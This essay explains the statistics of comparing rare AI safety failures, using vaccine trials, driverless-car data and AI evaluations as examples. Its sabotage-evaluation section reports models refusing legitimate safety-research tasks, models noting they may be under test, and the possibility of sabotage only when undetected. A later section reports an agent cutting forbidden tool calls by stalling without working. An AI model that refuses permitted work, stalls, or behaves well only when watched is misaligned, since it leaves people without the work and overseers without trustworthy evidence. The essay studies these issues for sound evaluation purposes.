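An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the two rates are equal. Zero failures for both versions never contradict it, but they don't contradict a small difference either. To argue that two versions are about equally safe, testers need an *equivalence test*. They first choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they consider too small to matter. They then check whether the data contradict both the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the margin and the assumption that it is better by at least the margin. A *non-inferiority test* checks only that the new version isn't worse than the old one by more than the margin, which is enough when the new version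 has some other advantage, such as a lower cost.

When neither arm shows a failure, the rule of three gives the smallest margin within which the company can claim the two versions are equivalent. If the new version's failure rate exceeds the old one's by m, the new rate must be at least m, because the old rate can't be negative. The rule's upper limit on the new rate after n clean trials, about 3/n, is therefore also an upper limit on m. The same reasoning applies if the old version has the higher rate. With 1,000 clean trials per arm, the company can claim equivalence within 0.3 percentage points. This is slightly tighter than Newcombe's 0.38 because an equivalence test normally allows a 5% error in each direction instead of 2.5%. Claiming equivalence within 0.1 points requires about 3,000 clean trials per arm.

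An equivalence margin that suits common failures can be useless for rare ones. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, both on their own and inside scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. Gringras preregistered a margin of ±2 percentage points. Two of the three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average. Both passed the equivalence test even though the drops were statistically significant, because a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin. Failures were common on some benchmarks. On one, the models gave flattering or overly agreeable answers about two-thirds of the time, so 2 points was a small part of the failure rate.

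A margin of ±2 points is too wide for catastrophic failures, because any two rates below 2% differ by less than 2 points. An agent that destroys a database in 1.5% of its runs would count as equivalent to one that does so in 0.01%, even though it fails 150 times as often. A double zero with only 149 trials per arm would pass the test. If testers expect a baseline rate of 0.1% and would care about a change of a third, the margin has to be about 0.03 points, which requires roughly 9,000 failure-free trials per arm. They could instead set the margin as a ratio, for example by requiring that the new version fail at most twice as often as the old one. Such a margin adjusts to the baseline rate, but a double zero can never satisfy it, no matter how many trials are run.

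### A trial designed to limit the risk ratio

The drug company Merck faced this problem with a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Another company had withdrawn its rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, from the US market in 1999, after doctors reported cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. RotaShield caused about one extra case per 10,000 infants, or 0.01 percentage points, so it would easily have passed a ±2-point equivalence test. A few vaccinated infants had developed the condition in the pre-licensing trials, but the excess wasn't statistically significant, and *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that those trials were not designed to assess this risk.

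Merck designed the Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial, or REST, to assess it for the new vaccine, RotaTeq. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, a paper whose authors include Merck staff, explain the design. About 50 in 100,000 infants develop intussusception each year without any vaccine. With 60,000 infants, half of them on a placebo, and about 102 days of exposure per infant, the planners expected

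60,000 × 102/365 × 50/100,000 ≈ 8

cases in both arms together if the vaccine was harmless. They set two conditions in advance. At no point could the vaccine arm have significantly more cases than the placebo arm, and at the end the 95% interval for the risk ratio had to lie at or below 10.

Merck's planners chose 10 because they expected so few cases. With only eight cases, that limit left little room for an uneven split. Four cases in each arm put the upper end of the exact interval at about 5.4, which passes. Five in the vaccine arm and three in the placebo arm put it at 10.7, which fails. A trial with no cases in either arm would also have failed, because the interval would have had no upper limit. If the infants enrolled so far provided too little evidence, the plan was to enroll another 10,000, up to a maximum of 100,000. In simulations, a harmless vaccine met both conditions 94% of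 the time, while a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk triggered an early warning 85% to 91% of the time.

The first 60,000 infants didn't satisfy the final condition, so Merck enrolled about 10,000 more. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports that six of 34,035 vaccinated infants developed intussusception within 42 days of a dose, against five of 34,003 who received the placebo. The published risk ratio was 1.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4, which satisfied the limit. The raw ratio is 1.2, but Merck's statisticians adjusted it to allow for enrolling infants in stages.

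RotaTeq turned out to carry a small risk that REST could not have found. After licensing, *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) used health records covering more than 500,000 first doses and estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, one would expect only half an extra case among REST's vaccinated infants. Pooling more clinical trials didn't reveal the risk either. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials of several vaccines, with 200,594 infants in total, and found 37 cases with vaccine and 37 with placebo. REST still answered its main question, whether RotaTeq was as risky as RotaShield. The Sentinel Initiative, a US programme that monitors the safety of medical products, judged that the trials before licensing had enough statistical power to detect a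 risk as large as RotaShield's.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

REST could enrol more infants until it had enough cases to compare, but many AI tests end with no failures at all. Kaur measures the value of such a result with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is either 0.1% or, if an intervention has halved it, 0.05%. The likelihood ratio for the higher rate after n clean trials is

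(0.999 / 0.9995)^n.

A clean run of 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so it multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. Halving the odds takes 1,386 clean prompts, and cutting them by a factor of ten takes 4,602. The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run cuts the odds on the higher rate by a factor of almost 14.

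A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean run, depending on the failure rates being compared. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 1.54, a bigger shift than a clean run produces toward the lower one. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average.

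The factor of 0.77 applies to each arm separately. If the old and new versions both pass 520 prompts without a failure, each becomes slightly more likely to have a failure rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%, but the results don't favor either version. They are equally likely whether the new version fails at 0.05% and the old one at 0.1%, or the reverse.

A clean result can be more informative if the test better distinguishes unsafe systems from safe ones. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, treated as a single trial, that would succeed against an unsafe system 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If such a campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts with a failure rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean results to match it. If the campaign would also succeed against a safe system 85% of the time, its failure would cut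 the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These success rates are illustrative. To measure the rate against an unsafe system, testers need a *positive control*, a system they know to be unsafe. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such systems but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

Kaur's paper, a preprint from July 2026, describes its mathematics as elementary, and anyone can check the 0.77 on a calculator. The assumed failure rates are less certain, because few laboratories publish estimates for their most advanced models. Test size is also limited in practice. If the maximum is 100,000 independent prompts, a test with no failures can't halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. How large a shift in the odds a company should require depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

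### How more testing can look like more safety

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one system is safer than another, which seems to be exactly what the company wants to know. With double zeros, this probability can depend entirely on the number of trials. Suppose every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand for each of two agents, A and B, and knowing one agent's rate gives no information about the other's. If A passes n_A trials without a failure and B passes n_B, the probability that A has the lower rate is

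(n_A + 1) / (n_A + n_B + 2).

For 10,000 clean trials of A and 1,000 of B, this is 10,001/11,002, or 91%. With equal numbers of trials it is always 50%.

The formula would give the same 91% if A and B were identical copies of one agent. The calculation is correct, but it assumes from the start that A and B are not identical. It also treats a failure rate of 50% as just as plausible as one near zero, so each agent's estimated failure rate starts high and falls with every clean trial. After testing, the average estimate is about 1 in 10,000 for A and 1 in 1,000 for B. Jeffreys's prior, which gives more weight to low rates, reduces the 91% to about 80%. Priors concentrated even more heavily near zero bring it closer to 50%.

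A cautious company may still choose A because its rule-of-three upper limit on the failure rate is lower, but another 9,000 trials of B without a failure would remove that advantage. With a prior that gives substantial weight to the two rates being equal, a longer test of A would not by itself lead to the claim that A's design is safer.

### No confirmed sabotage in four models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed sabotage by any of them (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model was given the role of a research assistant inside an AI company, while a second language model played the human users and supplied the output of the software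 tools. The tasks involved changing or monitoring the behaviour of an AI model, which in some scenarios was the tested model itself, and each task offered chances to do the work badly on purpose.

A language model acting as judge flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. Souly and colleagues read a subset of the flagged transcripts and concluded that all of those were false alarms, usually because the tested model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Their best guess was that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario, although they couldn't rule out sabotage. A ranking of the four models by number of flags could therefore have reflected the judge's errors. It is harder to know how often the judge missed real sabotage. The researchers found the judge difficult to tune because they had no confirmed cases to tune it on.

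The models also had different numbers of chances to fail. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. A model that refuses a task can't sabotage it in the way the test was designed to detect. The testing system could go back and try a different approach after a refusal, but running the same number of scenarios on each model still doesn't guarantee that each had the same number of chances to fail.

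Some models mentioned that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it, while the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Mentioning a test doesn't mean that a model changed its behaviour because of it, but a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could also produce zero failures.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection, or only after a trigger that the scenarios didn't include. They also tested a limited set of tasks and only one route to harm, the sabotage of safety research. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary covering the three Anthropic models, accordingly describes the result as "encouraging initial evidence". That is fair for each model on its own, but the zeros can't show which model is least likely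 to sabotage research. Even with 300 independent scenarios per model and a judge that never missed sabotage, the true sabotage rates of any two models could differ by up to 1.3 percentage points.

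## How many trials does it take to detect a real reduction?

A company can work out in advance whether a test is large enough to be worth running by calculating its power to detect a reduction of a given size. When failures are rare, power depends on how many failures the test produces and hardly at all on how many trials end safely. A failure rate ten times lower therefore requires about ten times as many trials for the same power.

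### An intervention that works perfectly

The easiest reduction to detect is a complete one. Suppose the old database agent deletes data in 0.3% of its runs, the approval rule prevents every deletion, and each version gets 1,000 trials. The new version will certainly record zero. Fisher's test then needs at least six deletions by the old version, which produces only three on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the chance of six or more:

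1 − e^(−3) × (1 + 3 + 3²/2! + 3³/3! + 3⁴/4! + 3⁵/5!) = 8.4%

A perfect intervention would therefore go undetected about eleven times in twelve.

The power rises quickly with the expected number of baseline failures, from 55% at six to 81% at eight and 93% at ten. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, so they need about eight expected failures in the baseline arm. That takes 8/0.003, or roughly 2,700 trials per arm, if the baseline failure rate is 0.3%, and 8 million per arm if it is one in a million. By the same calculation, 1,000 trials per arm are enough to detect a perfect intervention only if the baseline rate is at least 0.8%.

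After a result of 6 to 0, a repeat of the test has only a 55% chance of reaching significance again if the old version's true failure rate is 0.6% and the approval rule prevents every failure. A failed replication would therefore be weak evidence against the rule.

Many of the trials are needed to measure the old version's failure rate. If the company already knew from long use that the rate was 0.3%, it would need to test only the new version. About 1,230 trials without a failure would bring the upper end of the new version's two-sided 95% interval below 0.3%, and a version that never fails would always pass. This shortcut is safe only if the earlier failures came from the same kinds of task and the company counted them the same way.

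### Partial reductions

Most interventions prevent some failures and miss others. The standard formula for the number of trials per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the baseline rate and p₂ the treated rate. The observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant in a two-sided test. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push half of all studies below the line. Placing the true difference another 0.84 standard errors higher lets 80% of studies clear it.

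For a fall from 1% to 0.5%:

1. The squared sum of 1.96 and 0.84 is about 7.85.
2. The two variance terms are 0.0099 and 0.004975, which add up to 0.014875.
3. The squared difference between the rates is 0.005², or 0.000025.
4. So n = 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,670 trials per arm.

In a study of that size, the company should expect about 47 failures in the baseline arm and 23 in the treated arm, or about 70 in total. Kaur's smaller figure of 3,679 for the same reduction comes from a one-sided test, which uses 1.645 instead of 1.96.

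When both rates are small, 1 − p is almost 1 and the formula simplifies. If R is the risk ratio, the expected number of failures in both arms together is

7.85 × ((1 + R)/(1 − R))².

A study needs about 70 failures to detect a halving of the failure rate, whether the baseline rate is one in a hundred or one in a million. The baseline rate determines only how many trials it takes to observe that many failures. The table gives the trials needed in each arm for 80% power.

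| Baseline rate | Rate halved | Rate cut tenfold | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 1,100 | 790 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 11,000 | 7,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 110,000 | 79,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 1.1 million | 790,000 |
| Expected failures, both arms | about 70 | about 12 | about 8 |

Compared with detecting the complete elimination of failures, detecting a tenfold reduction takes only about 40% more trials, but detecting a halving takes six times as many. Detecting a 20% reduction takes about 640 failures across both arms, which at a baseline rate of 1 in 10,000 means more than 3.5 million trials per arm.

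The formula relies on a bell curve, so it slightly underestimates how many trials a test as conservative as Fisher's needs. To detect the halving from 1% to 0.5%, Fisher's test needs about 8% more trials, or roughly 5,100 per arm. The figures also assume that the company fixes the number of trials in advance, instead of stopping when the counts look good, and that the trials are independent. Correlated trials carry less information, so the company would need more of them.

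Kaur uses 100,000 independent prompts as an illustrative ceiling. With that many in each arm, a laboratory could reliably detect a halving of the failure rate only if the baseline rate was above about 1 in 2,100, and complete elimination only if it was above about 1 in 13,000.

### How much power existing tests have

Kaur calculated the power of eight existing test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate, simulating 8,000 comparisons for each combination of suite size and rates. At a baseline rate of 1%, none reached 80% power. Power ranged from 14.9% for the 250 prompts of XSTest to 59.3% for a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, a similar set of 400 harmful requests. At a baseline rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

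These percentages describe what a suite of each size could detect if every suite had the rate Kaur assumed. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The audit therefore doesn't rank the suites by quality or show that any particular comparison of two models was wrong.

For rare failures, Kaur's figures probably overstate the power to detect a reduction. The simulations used a one-sided test based on the bell curve, which counts even three baseline failures against none as significant, because 3/√3 is 1.73 and the cutoff is 1.645. By the coin-toss argument, if two equally safe models had three failures between them, all three would be the baseline's one time in eight. With Fisher's two-sided test, the power to detect a halving from 1% on AdvBench falls from 23% to about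 7%.

Low power makes a negative result hard to interpret. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether software that blocks forbidden tool calls also discourages AI agents from attempting them. They ran six models on requests designed to provoke such calls, with and without the blocking, and found "no detectable deterrent effect". Each model had about 750 runs in each condition. If a model attempted forbidden calls in around half its runs, where chance variation is greatest, a study of that size would have 80% power to detect a change of about 7 percentage points. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a large deterrent effect, though repeated runs of the same setup make the detectable change somewhat larger than 7 points. If forbidden calls had occurred once in 1,000 runs, the expected number per condition would have been less than one, and the failure to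 detect an effect would have been almost no evidence against deterrence.

### Why small studies exaggerate

An underpowered test usually misses a real improvement. When it does detect one, the estimated improvement is almost always too large, because a few failures must be split very unevenly between the arms for the difference to be significant. The next table shows the least uneven split that is significant under Fisher's test for several total numbers of failures, with arms of equal size.

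| Failures in total | Least lopsided significant split | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 88% |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 80% |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 75% |
| 42 | 28 to 14 | 50% |
| 70 | 44 to 26 | 41% |

With 12 failures or fewer, a result in favour of the new version is significant only if the estimated reduction is at least 80%. This holds even if the new version only halves the failure rate. In that case, each failure has a two in three chance of occurring in the baseline arm, and the chance that at least 10 of 12 occur there, which is the threshold for significance, is 18%. The estimated reduction averages 84% across those significant results. A study needs at least 42 failures for an accurate estimate of a halving to be significant.

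Statisticians call this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error. It appears when people look only at the comparisons that reached significance, which are the ones a company is most likely to announce. The counting method itself isn't biased, so if companies published every result, their estimates would fall on both sides of the true value.

A small study can also make the wrong version look safer. Suppose a test produces six failures, and the new version's true failure rate is half the old one's. The result is significant only if all six fall in the same arm. They all fall in the baseline arm 8.8% of the time and in the treated arm 0.14% of the time, so about one significant result in 65 points the wrong way. When the true effect is this large, a significant result is much more likely to exaggerate the effect than to reverse it. As the true effect shrinks towards zero, the share of significant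 results that point the wrong way rises towards one half.

Exaggerated estimates can then make the next study too small. A company that treats its 6 to 0 result as accurate will assume that the baseline failure rate is 0.6% and that the intervention prevents every failure, so it will plan a follow-up with about 1,300 trials per arm. If the true rates are 0.3% without the intervention and 0.15% with it, the company needs about 15,700 trials per arm, and the planned follow-up has less than a 5% chance of a significant result. The company would do better to plan a study that can detect the smallest reduction that would change its decision.

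### Driverless cars

Testing driverless cars against human drivers is the longest-running public attempt to compare an AI system with an alternative whose catastrophic failures are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, so at that rate the expected number of deaths was about 0.01.

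By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet needs 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing an improvement takes far more miles. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock estimated that 5 billion miles would give 50% power and 11 billion would give 80%. By their estimate, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 518 years to cover the 11 billion. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to detect.

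Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known exactly, and they pointed out that estimating it would require still more driving. If both groups drove equal distances, the cars and the human drivers would each need about 25 billion miles, rather than 11 billion for the cars alone. This matters little in practice because people in the United States drive about 3 trillion miles a year. Waymo, the robotaxi company, illustrated this with data on 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million driverless miles. Once the human comparison group exceeded 100 million miles, adding more human driving barely changed the confidence interval, because almost all the uncertainty came from the smaller, driverless group.

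By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo had about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark. If the benchmark is accurate, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

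The expected number of events matters more than the percentage reduction, as Waymo's figures for individual cities show. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in these crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because its cars had none there. At its benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 10 over the same distance in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of seeing none would be less than 0.01% in Los Angeles, about 3% in Austin and about 15% in Atlanta. The 100% reduction in Atlanta is therefore weak evidence on its own.

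An independent analysis supports the finding for less serious crashes. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. The rate for all police-reportable crashes was 68% lower overall, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Some critics cited by Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. More miles cannot settle that objection, because the critics dispute the cause of the reduction, not the difference in counts.

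Deaths are still too rare to compare precisely. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires. With one death, whoever was at fault, the upper 95% limit on the cars' rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark because it includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates differ so much from place to place.

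The time needed to detect a reduction in deaths depends mostly on its true size. Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in 2026, almost ten times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet. If its cars cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would give at least 80% power, and the company would reach that distance around the end of 2027. A 50% reduction would take about 1.8 billion miles, or until 2033, and a 20% reduction would take more than 50 years. The distances for the 80% and 50% reductions come from exact Poisson calculations, because RAND's formula uses a bell curve that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. For an 80% reduction, their formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than even a fleet with no deaths would need.

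Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, reduce the mileage needed by using the other evidence of safety that developers usually have before they put a car on the road. An assessor might be 90% confident, from simulations and checks on the emergency braking system, that a car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a record without deaths, that prior gives a 90% probability that the car's death rate is exactly a hundredth of the human rate and a 10% probability that it is just above the human rate. About 69 million miles without a death would then raise the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver from 90% to 95%. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 273 million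 miles, so the saving depends on how well the earlier evidence justifies the 90%.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that a car's failure rate can change with each software update and each new city. Adding up all of a fleet's miles assumes that they are trials of a single system, which becomes harder to defend the longer the comparison takes. If it takes until 2033 to show that a fleet has halved deaths, the fleet will probably be running very different software by then.

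## Are the trials independent and the failures counted correctly?

A power calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that testers correctly score each one as a failure or not. Tests of AI systems often break both assumptions. Scoring errors can be a worse problem than dependence, because they can hide a real reduction in failures or make a false one appear, and running more trials doesn't remove them.

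### Ten runs of the same task

Suppose the company has only 100 different tasks for its database agent and reaches 1,000 trials by running each task ten times. A confusingly worded task may make the agent fail repeatedly, while most tasks never do. Ten runs of one task then provide less information than one run each of ten different tasks.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always end the same way. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second run of a task fails, given that the first one did.

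To see how ρ affects precision, take m runs of one task, and let v be the variance of a single run's outcome. If the runs were independent, the variance of the number of failures would be m × v. Correlation adds ρ × v for every ordered pair of runs, and there are m(m − 1) such pairs, so the variance becomes

m × v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would provide as much information. With ten runs per task and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the company's 1,000 trials have an effective sample size of about 526. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is 100, and more runs of the same tasks add no information.

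If none of the 1,000 runs ends in a deletion, the rule of three applied to 526 trials gives an upper limit of 0.57% instead of 0.3%. This limit is approximate because the chance of seeing no failures depends on exactly how the failures cluster. If a few tasks fail in 10% of their runs and the rest never fail, ρ is still about 0.1, but an exact calculation gives a limit of about 0.45%. The company can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, and six failures give only a crude estimate. It avoids the problem by spending its budget on new tasks instead of repeats.

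When testers repeat tasks, they can check whether a finding depends on the repeats. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each configuration of their tool-call benchmark three times, and they acknowledge that their standard errors were too small because the runs shared a model and scenario. They therefore repeated the analysis 100 times, each time with one randomly chosen run per configuration. Of 16 significant differences between system prompts, 13 were large enough to stay significant with a third of the data. The same check would reduce a 6 to 0 difference in failures to about 2 to 0, which would not be significant.

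Repeats of one task can support a claim about that task. Suppose all six of the old version's deletions came from a single task. The old version failed that task in six of ten runs, and the new version failed it in none. Fisher's test on those 20 runs gives a p-value of 0.011, which is good evidence that the approval rule helps with that task. But the old version failed on only one of the 100 tasks, so the company can't tell how often the rule will help on others.

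### What counts as one trial

The right unit for a trial depends on the claim that the testers want to make. The table lists the usual choices.

| Unit | What varies between trials | What the failure rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The model's random choice of words | How often one prompt leads to harm |
| Prompt | The request | The share of requests that lead to harm |
| Scenario | The setting, tools and data | The share of situations that lead to harm |
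| Campaign | The attackers and their strategy | How often a sustained attack succeeds |
| Training run | The random elements of training | How often a training method produces an unsafe model |

The same count can mean very different rates if the unit is unclear. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in 2023, Gizmodo reported that the company had tried 328 harmful prompts on the model and judged the response harmful in four cases, or 1.2% of prompts. Anthropic used an automated test for its red-team evaluation and regularly checked the results by hand.

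Suppose that testers draw five responses to each of 328 prompts and count a prompt as failed if any of the five is harmful. Four failed prompts could mean anything from four harmful responses out of 1,640 (0.24%), if each prompt produced one, to 20 (1.2%), if all five responses to each were harmful. In the first case the model fails only occasionally on those prompts, while in the second an attacker could use any of them to get harmful responses reliably.

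The counting rule can also make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety. If each response has a 0.24% chance of being harmful, whatever the prompt, a test with five responses per prompt has four failed prompts on average, compared with 0.8 for a test with one response per prompt.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in published comparisons of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. In one study, a new technique had 392 attempts at each prompt and succeeded on 89% of prompts, while an established technique was scored on a single response to each prompt and succeeded on 31%. A prompt that produces a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 attempts. The researchers also gave 160 unmodified prompts to Meta's Llama 2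 and drew 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as harmful, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak.

A low failure count can mean that the system had few opportunities to fail, as with the refusals in AISI's tests. Cartagena and Teixeira found that DeepSeek V3.2 made no forbidden tool calls in 21% of runs under a neutral prompt and in 50% under a prompt that encouraged it to use tools. Most of the improvement came from runs in which the model called no tools at all, which rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share with no forbidden calls rose only from 14% to 22%. If the company's new agent stalls before it reaches the database, its deletion count will fall, but the customer's work will be left undone.

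When an intervention changes how a company trains a model, each training run is one trial. Testing a trained model on 100,000 prompts measures that model's failure rate precisely, but it is still only one trial of the training method. Training has random elements, such as the order of the examples, so a second run of the same method could produce a model that behaves differently. If the method produces a dangerous model one time in five, a company that trains a single model has an 80% chance of getting a safe one, which will pass the test no matter how many prompts the company uses.

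Comparing two training methods requires several models from each. Even if three models trained with the new method all pass and three trained with the old one all fail, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With four of each, it would be 0.029. A laboratory that recommends the method to others needs these extra models, but a company deciding whether to release one particular model doesn't, because its claim is about that model alone.

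An intervention can even have opposite effects on different models. Gringras tested a scaffold that splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On the same questions about flattery and undue agreement, the scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Two models from different companies probably differ more than two training runs of one method, but researchers could not have learned the scaffold's effect on Llama 4 from thousands of trials on Opus 4.6.

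### Running both versions on the same tasks

The company can remove one source of variation by giving both versions the same tasks. Each task then produces a pair of outcomes. If both versions fail on a task, or neither does, that pair doesn't favour either version. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the *discordant* pairs, in which exactly one version fails. If the versions are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that fails in a discordant pair, so the exact test is another coin-toss calculation.

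*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study why AI agents fail at long computer-security tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find information it needed later, apparently because it kept trying to log in to one service when the information was on another. The researchers generated 92 versions of a task and ran the agent on each with a hint about the services, and again with an equally long but unhelpful message.

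In the 87 usable pairs, the agent found the information 83 times with the hint and 57 times with the unhelpful message. It succeeded in both runs of 54 pairs and in neither run of one pair. In the 32 discordant pairs, where only one run succeeded, that run had the hint in 29 pairs and the unhelpful message in 3. A set of 32 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about once in 390,000 attempts.

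Pairing added almost no power in this study. If the two runs in a pair were unrelated, we would expect both to succeed in about 54 of the 87 pairs (87 × 0.954 × 0.655), which is the number observed. An unpaired test would have reached the same conclusion.

Pairing adds power when both versions fail on the same tasks. Suppose the old version fails on 12 of 1,000 tasks and the new version on 6. If the old version also fails on all six of the tasks the new one fails, the discordant pairs (tasks that only one version fails) split 6 to 0 and the p-value is 0.031. If the two versions fail on entirely different tasks, the split is 12 to 6 and the p-value is 0.24, the same as in an unpaired comparison.

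When failures are rare, both versions rarely fail on the same task unless a few tasks cause most of the failures. If the old version fails six times and the new one never does, no failures overlap, and the p-value is 0.031 whether the tasks are paired or separate. Pairing is still worthwhile because it stops one version from getting harder tasks than the other. Without it, a company that compares last year's test of the old version with this year's test of the new one may only be measuring a change in the tasks.

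A paired study can also produce the equivalent of a double zero. In an earlier attempt, Shao and colleagues tried a different intervention, which reminded the agent of the information it had already found. They ran five pairs, but both runs got far enough to receive the message in only two of them, and all four of those runs succeeded. With no discordant pairs, the experiment provided little information about whether the reminder helped.

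When Shao and colleagues repeated the 92-task study with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint had the opposite effect. The first study's tiny p-value was strong evidence only about the model it tested.

Crashed runs need the same care as failures, because even a few crashes can outnumber the failures. A fault in the testing software ended seven of the 276 runs in the Gemini 2.5 study. Five of those runs had the unhelpful message, two had no message and none had the hint. Shao and colleagues kept the crashes in the record, excluded the affected pairs and calculated how much the missing outcomes could matter. The discordant pairs split 29 to 3, so five missing runs couldn't overturn the result. But if five of the new database agent's runs crashed before anyone could check for deletions, a 6 to 0 result could really be 6 to 5.

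### Why false alarms swamp rare failures

For the database agent, a program can detect failures by comparing the records before and after each trial. Many other harms require a judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions would report about 41 failures even if the model never misled anyone.

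A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless trials that it leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags real failures at a rate of sensitivity × p. It also flags some of the harmless trials, which make up a share 1 − p of the total, and it does so with probability 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

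Take a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and suppose that an intervention halves the true failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. The observed rate before the intervention is

0.9 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998 = 1.18%,

and afterwards it is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 1.09%.

With this judge, a real reduction of 50% looks like a reduction of less than 8%. A study would need about 222,000 trials per arm for 80% power, compared with about 23,500 with a perfect judge.

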